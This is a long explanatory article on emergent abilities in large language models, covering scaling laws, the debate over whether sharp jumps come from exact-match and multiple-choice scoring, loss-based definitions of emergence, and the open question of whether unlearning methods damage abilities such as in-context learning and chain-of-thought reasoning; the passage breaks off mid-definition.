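# Emergent abilities in large language models, and what unlearning costs them

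## What are emergent abilities, and why ask what unlearning does to them?

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Three-digit addition is a standard example. Early models with a few billion parameters almost never got it right, while a model with 175 billion usually did. Unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained model, such as a person's private data, a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, without retraining the model from the start. Most unlearning methods change the model's parameters, which its other abilities also depend on. Trying to remove one book might therefore also weaken the model's arithmetic, multi-step reasoning or programming.

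### Language models and scale

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a small unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark, or a digit or two. To produce an answer, the software that runs the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine the probabilities. Much of the early evidence on emergence comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 in several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters.

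Pre-training sets these numbers. The developer runs the network over a very large body of text, and an optimisation algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that really came next would have received higher probabilities. The pre-training loss measures how far the predictions still fall short. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

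the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Lower is better. A perfect score would be zero, but real text is never that predictable.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, or $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. This rule is useful for checking published figures. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and the 175-billion version about 3.1 × 10²³, which by this rule gives roughly 300 billion training tokens for each. When every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, compute and parameters rise together, so "scale" can mean either.

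As scale grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is an equation for that curve. The form that DeepMind fitted in 2022 for its model Chinchilla is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. The remaining letters are constants fitted to data. A developer can train a handful of small models, fit the curve and forecast the loss of a much larger model before training it. But the forecast is for the average loss over all tokens. Very few tokens in a general body of text are the last digit of a sum, so the average can fall steadily without any visible change in the model's arithmetic.

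### The definition and its two parts

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how a large enough quantitative change in a system can produce qualitatively new behaviour.

By this definition, an ability must be absent below some scale, which in practice means that smaller models score at the level of guessing. Its appearance must also be impossible to forecast by extending the smaller models' results, and it is, since scores at chance level show no trend. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays flat and then rises steeply, which Wei and colleagues liken to a phase transition.

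They treat the second part as a consequence of the first. That follows if the task score is the only evidence available, but not in general. Another quantity, such as the probability that a small model assigns to the right answer, might have been rising all along, in which case the ability would be absent from small models but still predictable from them. Much of the later dispute is about this difference between absence and unpredictability.

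*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys other definitions, including a popular one that equates emergence with in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, whether or not the skill appears suddenly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who come from complexity science, set a much stricter standard. They hold that no benchmark curve, jagged or smooth, can show that an ability is emergent. That requires finding a compressed internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without referring to individual weights. Berti and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested by this standard. Most academic work still uses the 2022 definition, and researchers on unlearning cite it.

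### What the catalogue contains

Many of the catalogued abilities depend on few-shot prompting. The tester writes a few solved examples into the prompt (such as two film reviews, each labelled positive or negative), adds an unsolved one and lets the model continue. The model's parameters don't change. The baseline is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions.

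The models' performance depends heavily on the examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks without these examples. The models scored barely above guessing on all but two tasks, one of which relies on memory and the other on formal grammar. Berti and colleagues reasonably doubt that this result carries over to newer models. For the models in the original catalogue, however, it suggests that many separate "abilities" depend on one shared skill, learning from the prompt.

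Arithmetic shows emergence most clearly. One test in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues show that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then climbs sharply at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA's at 68 billion, or about 10²³. Only the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could do sums with four or five digits.

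Such a threshold is the size at which accuracy starts to rise from near zero, which can be well below the size at which a model can do the task. For three-digit addition alone, Berti and colleagues cite figures from Ganguli and colleagues (2022) of 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Accuracy starts to rise at 13 billion, but a model of that size still gets more than nine sums in ten wrong.

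Scores on MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests on subjects from history and law to mathematics, follow a similar pattern at a higher level of compute. GPT-3 and two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, do no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP or below (roughly 10 billion parameters), but do much better at 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute is a better guide to this ability than parameter count. Gopher and Chinchilla both reach the higher scores with about the same compute, but Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla, which was trained on more text, has 70 billion.

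Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two different sentences. With one example in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla do no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the network's design, which reads in one direction and learns by predicting the next token, and they proposed training a bidirectional model of comparable size. Google instead scaled up a network of the same basic kind. Its PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, scored clearly above chance, which showed that the design did not rule out success on this task. However, the next-smallest PaLM model has 62 billion parameters and used between an eighth and a ninth of the compute, so the plot can't show whether performance jumped or climbed gradually between the two sizes.

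### Chain of thought, and why a technique can be emergent

Multi-step reasoning was identified as an emergent ability in a different way, through chain-of-thought prompting. The examples in the prompt include their intermediate steps, and the model then writes its own steps before it answers. Suppose a family buys four tickets at 12 euros each and pays with 60 euros. A model that answers directly has to produce the change at once. A model that uses a chain of thought first writes that four tickets cost 48 euros, then that 60 minus 48 is 12. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so a long calculation becomes several short ones.

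Wei and colleagues report that a chain of thought improved LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems only in the larger models, those trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

A prompting technique is not an ability in the everyday sense, and its place in the catalogue needs a rule of its own. Write $S_{\text{with}}(C)$ for a model's score with the technique at training compute $C$, and $S_{\text{without}}(C)$ for the same model's score without it. The gain is

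$$\Delta(C) = S_{\text{with}}(C) - S_{\text{without}}(C).$$

Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it has no effect on small models or makes them worse, but improves large ones. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. The "scratchpad", a technique in which developers train a model to write down intermediate results, began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

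The gain from chain of thought is measured against the same model answering directly, whereas performance on few-shot tasks is measured against chance. Unlearning could remove that entire gain and leave the model's direct answers intact, and a test of direct answers would not detect the loss.

The table gives the smallest scale at which Wei and colleagues list a selection of these abilities.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
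|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Addition and subtraction, 3 digits | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Instruction following after tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, StrategyQA (questions that need several inferences) | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
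| Addition and subtraction, 4–5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Compute grows by a factor of nearly thirty thousand from the top row to the bottom. Emergent abilities do not all appear at the same model size, and Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for where the thresholds fall. They suggest that a task that takes $l$ steps in sequence may need a network with at least on the order of $l$ layers, and that a task that draws on facts needs enough parameters to store them.

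### How far the thresholds can be trusted

Wei and colleagues never claimed that an ability requires a particular scale, and their own evidence gives good reasons not to. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance, while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion score near chance despite using more training compute. Better data may explain this, since PaLM's contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Design details, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits, may also explain it. Nobody has separated these causes, because training large models that differ in only one respect would cost too much.

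The model size needed for an ability also drops once researchers know what they are looking for. Instruction tuning seemed to need 68 billion parameters until another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT with human feedback, and human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models.

Wei and colleagues also cautioned that exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right, may make gradual gains look like a jump. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because multiple-choice tests show jumps as well.

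The models in the table date from 2020 to 2022, and their parameter counts are badly out of date as a guide to what size of model can do these tasks today. Berti and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. Among 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the gains from additional size levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. By comparison, GPT-3-generation models with 10 billion parameters still scored no better than chance on MMLU. On six harder benchmarks, with 4,569 models, the gains levelled off at about 84 billion. The 7 billion figure is not a new threshold to replace the old one, because gains can level off before a task is solved and these models differ in training data as well as in size.

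Part of that fall comes from measuring the threshold in parameters. Developers now often train small models on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. By the six-operations rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the largest GPT-3 took. The threshold in compute may well have fallen much less than the threshold in parameters.

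### Large reasoning models

Berti and colleagues also extend the term to large reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering. They also allow the models extra computation while working on a problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, o1 scored 83.3%, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 13.4%. Berti and colleagues count planning, self-correction and abandoning unpromising approaches among these models' emergent abilities.

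The meaning of emergence has changed here. These comparisons are between training methods rather than between small and large models, and some of the survey's evidence suggests causes other than size. Ye and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to several models of modest size, rewarding correct answers and exploration separately. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, improved by 23% on a set of competition problems and began to backtrack and check its own work. When they rewarded only correct answers, such behaviour appeared in just one of the combinations of model and subject that they tried. This is not emergence under the 2022 definition, because the behaviour came from a change in training and not from an increase in size.

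Large reasoning models still belong in the discussion because they solve difficult problems mostly through multi-step reasoning in the chain of thought. Damage to that reasoning would weaken the ability people use them for.

### The question about unlearning

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while keeping the rest. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim as removing the influence of specific training data while preserving the model's performance on the remaining data.

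Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, widen the target of unlearning from data to capabilities. A copyright holder cares about a particular text, while someone worried about weapons cares about what the model can do, whichever documents it learned that from. In both cases the clean solution would be to retrain the model without the offending data, but this is usually impractical for a large model, so developers alter the finished model instead.

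Evidence from other ways of modifying a trained model suggests that such alterations may put emergent abilities at risk. Berti and colleagues report tests of quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits to save memory, on models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most emergent abilities survived at four bits per parameter, but in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning often fell to nearly random levels at two bits.

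A second case is closer to unlearning because it involves further training. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued to train Llama 2 7B, an English-centred model, on text in other languages, including Basque. One version was trained only on the new language, and another on the new language mixed with 20% English. Both became almost equally good at predicting text in the new language. Yet the version without English lost nearly all of its in-context learning within the first 2,000 training steps, while the mixed version kept more than 94% of it. The gap between them on multiple-choice tests eventually reached seven percentage points. The analogy with unlearning is limited, since adapting a model to Basque is not the same as making it forget something. Still, training for one purpose nearly eliminated a general skill while the usual measure of progress looked fine, and a modest share of the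 old kind of data was enough to prevent most of the loss.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety as fields where the same information can serve harmful and beneficial ends. Removing that information could harm legitimate uses, even if the unlearning method worked exactly as intended.

Among the challenges that language models pose for unlearning, Liu and colleagues include the effect of unlearning on emergent abilities and scaling laws, which they write "remains unclear". They ask for evaluations that test these abilities and single out augmented prompting, the part of the 2022 catalogue that includes chain of thought. Both passages are in the paper's December 2024 revision. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has accepted the paper.

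Their overview of earlier work shows that few unlearning studies had tested emergent abilities. It lists how each of about twenty studies checked that the rest of the model still worked. Most used language-understanding benchmarks, measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text, or asked questions about facts the model was not meant to forget. Three used some kind of reasoning task, and one made no check. None of the listed tests measured code generation or the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

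Liu and colleagues also argue against judging forgetting and retained abilities separately. They recommend comparing methods by a Pareto front. A model is on the front if every model that beats it on one measure does worse than it on another. This way, a method can't win by forgetting thoroughly and wrecking the model, or by leaving the model untouched and forgetting nothing. Someone still has to decide beforehand which abilities should survive, and Liu and colleagues admit that this is hard for abilities closely related to the target, as when a model has to forget economics but keep econometrics.

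## Are the sharp jumps produced by how performance is scored?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported emergent abilities appear as sharp jumps because of the scoring rule researchers chose. As models get larger, their answers can improve steadily while their scores stay near zero and then climb within a short range of sizes.

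### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

Their argument starts with scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls as a power law in its number of parameters $N$,

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The exact form is only an illustration, since the argument needs nothing more than a smooth decline. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability that the model gives to the correct token is $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

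Now suppose that the correct answer is $L$ tokens long and that the tester scores it by exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = \exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\alpha}\right).$$

A gentler rule, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about $L(1-p)$, which is a straight line in $p$. For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give very different pictures of the same models:

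| Probability of each correct token, $p$ | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact-match accuracy, $p^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three errors per answer and adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. Going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and adds 80 points. (The same arithmetic applies to a model that gets slightly worse, which will matter for unlearning.)

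Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with $p = 0.50$ answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test and appearing to lack the ability. Testing only a few large models exaggerates the effect further, because the plot can't show a gradual climb between them.

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, since a model may answer with a single letter. The tester marks an answer right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score, where lower is better, changes far less. For two options it is essentially the squared gap between 1 and the correct option's probability, so the same rise lowers it from 0.26 to 0.24. Average accuracy over a whole test will jump only if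 many answers switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-scored arithmetic by the four GPT-3 models available to them through OpenAI's public interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size.

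They then generated more test questions to measure very low accuracies. Even the smallest model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because the models' outputs stay fixed and only the measurement changes. However, it comes from only a few models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where the published jump in arithmetic occurs, so a smooth line through that gap is partly an assumption.

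Schaeffer and colleagues' second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. If emergence were a property of a task and a model family, it should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. They looked for it with an existing index that divides the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so a curve that stays flat and then jumps gets a high value. At most five of the 39 scoring rules produced such curves. Because the index only identifies possible cases, they also used Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of which appeared under just two rules, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

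The 92% figure would be weak evidence that scoring produces the jumps if nearly all BIG-Bench tasks used only those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the benchmark often scores one task in several ways, so jumps could have appeared under other rules. They also took tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

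Chance alone could also make some performance curves look like leaps, because there are so many that researchers could inspect. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 scoring rules and ten model families makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million, apparently a slip).

For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and rebuild their input, on photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, a sharp "ability" to rebuild images appeared. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a group of up to five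 correctly.

The vision experiments show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump. A jump in a language model could still have another cause. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and they conclude only that some claimed examples appear to be mirages.

### Why wrong options make multiple-choice scores unpredictable

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that a smooth measure often doesn't make abilities easier to forecast on multiple-choice tests, though it should. They tested five families of openly released models on twelve benchmarks and, for each question, traced the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

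The starting point is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability itself. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}.$$

Finally, the tester marks the answer right if the correct option has the largest share.

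For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the score at each step correlated with training compute. On the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. After the rescaling, only 40% of them did. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

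The problem comes from the denominator, which includes the probabilities of the wrong options. On a question with four options, a small model might give 0.02 to the right option and 0.01 to each wrong one. A larger model might give 0.04 to the right option, 0.05 to one wrong option and 0.005 to each of the other two. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability, but after rescaling, that option's share is 0.4 for both models. The small model still gets the question right, while the larger one gets it wrong because it gives a wrong option the highest probability.

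These shifts don't cancel out over many questions. Probability that moves between two wrong options affects the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, but that for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. A good forecast might need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone can fit such trends reliably.

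Wei and colleagues reported a related pattern in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities that LaMDA assigned to right and wrong options moved together in the smaller models. The two separated at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially.

The 2024 result limits what we can conclude from the earlier paper, because a curve can look smooth and still be hard to predict. Switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's visible jumps, but that score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Although it followed compute more closely than accuracy did, it could not restore the predictability lost in the rescaling step.

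### The same curve under greedy decoding

The $p^L$ derivation treats $p$ as the chance of producing the correct token, which is right when the software samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. Many tests instead use greedy decoding, where the software always chooses the most probable token, so only the correct token's rank matters. If the correct token has a probability of 0.28, the software chooses it when every other token has a lower probability, but not when another has 0.30.

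Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, filled this gap. They defined $\text{RBP}_k$ as the share of cases in which the correct token is among the model's $k$ most probable ones. $\text{RBP}_1$ is the token accuracy of greedy decoding. Larger values of $k$ are relevant to top-$k$ sampling, which picks at random from a shortlist. They measured it on encyclopedia articles, program code, legal documents and multi-step questions, using 24 models from four families, and found that

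$$-\log \text{RBP}_k \propto S^{-\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the number of parameters outside the model's embedding layers. The fit was close for $k$ up to about 100. It broke down when $k$ approached the size of the model's whole vocabulary.

If success means getting $n$ tokens in a row within the top $k$, and the positions are independent, then the chance of success is

$$(\text{RBP}_k)^n \approx \exp(-C\,n\,S^{-\alpha})$$

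for some constant $C$. This is the same S-shaped curve as before. It stays near zero for small models, rises, and levels off near one. Yue and colleagues conclude that a smooth law for single tokens is enough to explain the apparent jump under greedy decoding as well. Their evidence concerns runs of tokens in existing text, however, and they didn't re-score the tasks on which other researchers had claimed emergence.

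### How far the formula can be trusted

Yue and colleagues also write that longer sequences make the transition sharper. Their own formula doesn't support this when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale, as it normally is. On that scale, multiplying $n$ by a constant shifts the curve towards larger models without changing its shape. Only the exponent $\alpha$ determines how steep the curve is.

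This allows a rough check against real arithmetic scores. If accuracy is $p^L$, then $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ equals $L$ times the loss per token, and the length cancels when we compare two models. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. The loss on these sums must then have fallen by a factor of about 11 while the model grew by a factor of 13, which gives an exponent of about 0.9. Yue and colleagues found exponents between about 0.05 and 0.13 for greedy decoding on ordinary text and code. With an exponent of 0.13, accuracy would have risen from 8% to only about 16%.

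Exact-match scoring can explain why a smooth gain in single-digit accuracy looks like a jump in accuracy on whole sums, but not why the model improved so much faster at the digits of sums than at text in general. Two data points can't settle much, but that difference is large. Even allowing for the scoring, someone who knew only the general scaling law would not have predicted the jump.

The formula also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent and that the error rate is constant. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is really true. For a sum that the model answers directly, dependence between tokens is the lesser problem. A language model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it, so its chance of producing the whole correct answer by random sampling is exactly the product of the correct tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the correct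 tokens before it. The formula is approximate because it replaces all these probabilities with one average. Suppose that answers are ten tokens long, and that half the questions on a test are trivial, with $p = 1$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.8$. The average is 0.9, so $p^{10}$ predicts an accuracy of 35%, but the true figure is about 55%.

For tasks with many steps, researchers often use the same formula with steps in place of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate how long a task a model can complete. Setting $p^H$ equal to a desired success rate $s$ gives a length of $H = \ln s / \ln p$. At a success rate of one half, raising step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the feasible task ten times longer, from 69 steps to 693. However, the paper also reports that models' step accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks.

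The error can be large in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents had to complete long sequences of dependent calls to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average. If failures were independent, its success rate over 20 segments would be about 35%, but the observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks the final result and the earlier steps it depends on but skips some intermediate checks. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to genuine competence.

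The formula also fails when a model can recover from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats $p^N$ as only a baseline for this reason, although it also cites evidence that agents often fail to recover after a first mistake. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model may notice a mistake in its working and still reach the right answer, whereas a wrong digit in a direct answer is final under exact match. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also objects to the assumption that errors are independent, because a model reads back over its own earlier output, and because error rates sometimes fall later in a sequence, which simple accumulation can't explain. The $p^L$ curve therefore describes short, directly written answers better than long reasoning.

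### When only a complete answer is useful

A score that gives no partial credit can still measure the right thing. Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied to the mirage argument with the sum 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would show little about whether the model can add. The same is true of partial credit for a program that fails every test because of one wrong token.

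Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sharp jumps in a model's score to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Measuring height reveals the steady progress, but the athlete still has to clear the hurdle. The post adds that many real tasks need several things to go right at once, and that nobody may know how to divide such a task into simple, predictable parts before a model has solved it. In that case, the smooth measure would be available only in hindsight.

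Wei and colleagues objected in 2022 that jumps also occur on classification tasks such as multiple-choice tests. This is a good objection to $p^L$ as a complete explanation, because those tasks involve no long answer in which small errors could multiply. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim about scoring, because choosing the most probable option also creates a threshold. Wei and colleagues also pointed out that a jump in final answers doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

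They had also tried scores that give partial credit. On three tasks with written answers, the jump stayed at the same scale under BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlapping words, and under BLEURT. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and one common form of ROUGE also change abruptly. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a three-word answer identical to the correct one can score zero. In their simulations, a small rise in token errors made both scores fall sharply. Their reply weakens the evidence considerably but doesn't address BLEURT.

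The two sides agree more than the word "mirage" suggests, because Wei and colleagues accepted that the scores had hidden real progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters, even though those models still scored close to chance. But they had no way to use that progress to predict when the scores would rise, and Wei later wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could.

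Later work has improved these forecasts, but they are still not dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data on forecasting task performance from pre-training loss. Simple linear trends, sometimes after a transformation of the scores, fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve. This supports the view that token-level losses contain useful early information. But the network also needs past accuracy, and a method with a low average error over many tasks could still miss a rare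 jump.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the literature that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, accepts the metric explanation for some reported jumps and rejects it for others. The metric may not explain the jump on one of the 2022 tasks, transliterating words from the International Phonetic Alphabet. LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on this task had a large kink that Wei considers hard to predict. Exact-match scoring can't have produced the kink, because cross-entropy loss gives credit for every gain in probability.

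## Do some abilities appear abruptly on continuous measures too?

Continuous measures remove some jumps but not all. Wei's example, the kink in LaMDA's loss on phonetic transliteration, comes from one task and one family of models. Researchers have since found other abilities that stay at chance level on continuous measures and then begin to improve. They have also seen small models learn simple skills abruptly during training. Luck also plays a part, since the same model trained twice may learn a skill in only one of the runs.

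### Comparing models by their pre-training loss

Model size and training compute are imperfect guides to how much a model has learned, because the same compute can give different losses depending on how the developer divides it between parameters and text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared models by pre-training loss. They trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same architecture, the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks.

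On each benchmark, the checkpoints of all three model sizes fell on a single curve when their scores were plotted against loss. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were the same. The three sizes followed different curves on most tasks when scores were plotted against compute.

On eight of the benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to climb. The shared threshold is surprising, since two of these are multiple-choice exams and two require worked solutions to mathematical problems. Du and colleagues suspect that these tasks start late because they are harder. They also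 trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and those stayed close to chance on all four.

MMLU accuracy gives no credit for a near miss, so the flat stretch could still have come from the scoring. Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same bend at about the same loss. The Brier score had already been improving before that point, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with answering questions. They calculate the score for a question with four options as

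$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}(y_j-\hat{y}_j)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model has made any use of the question. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean that the model has stopped favouring one letter, so 0.75 is the chance level, and the checkpoints did not beat it until they reached the loss threshold.

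Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks whose jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. They read the published plot as showing that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on those tasks, in which case the threshold would remain. But this reading depends on their assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support for the MMLU result. It used a different family of models, OpenLLaMA, and still found emergence on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when performance was measured with a continuous score based on probabilities.

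These results are evidence against the idea that a continuous measure will always show steady progress from the start. They don't show a sudden jump, however. Past the threshold, the scores in Du and colleagues' experiments climb gradually as the loss falls. Du and colleagues also didn't try a continuous measure on GSM8K, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there.

### A definition based on loss

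Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If 0 stands for chance level, performance at loss $L$ is

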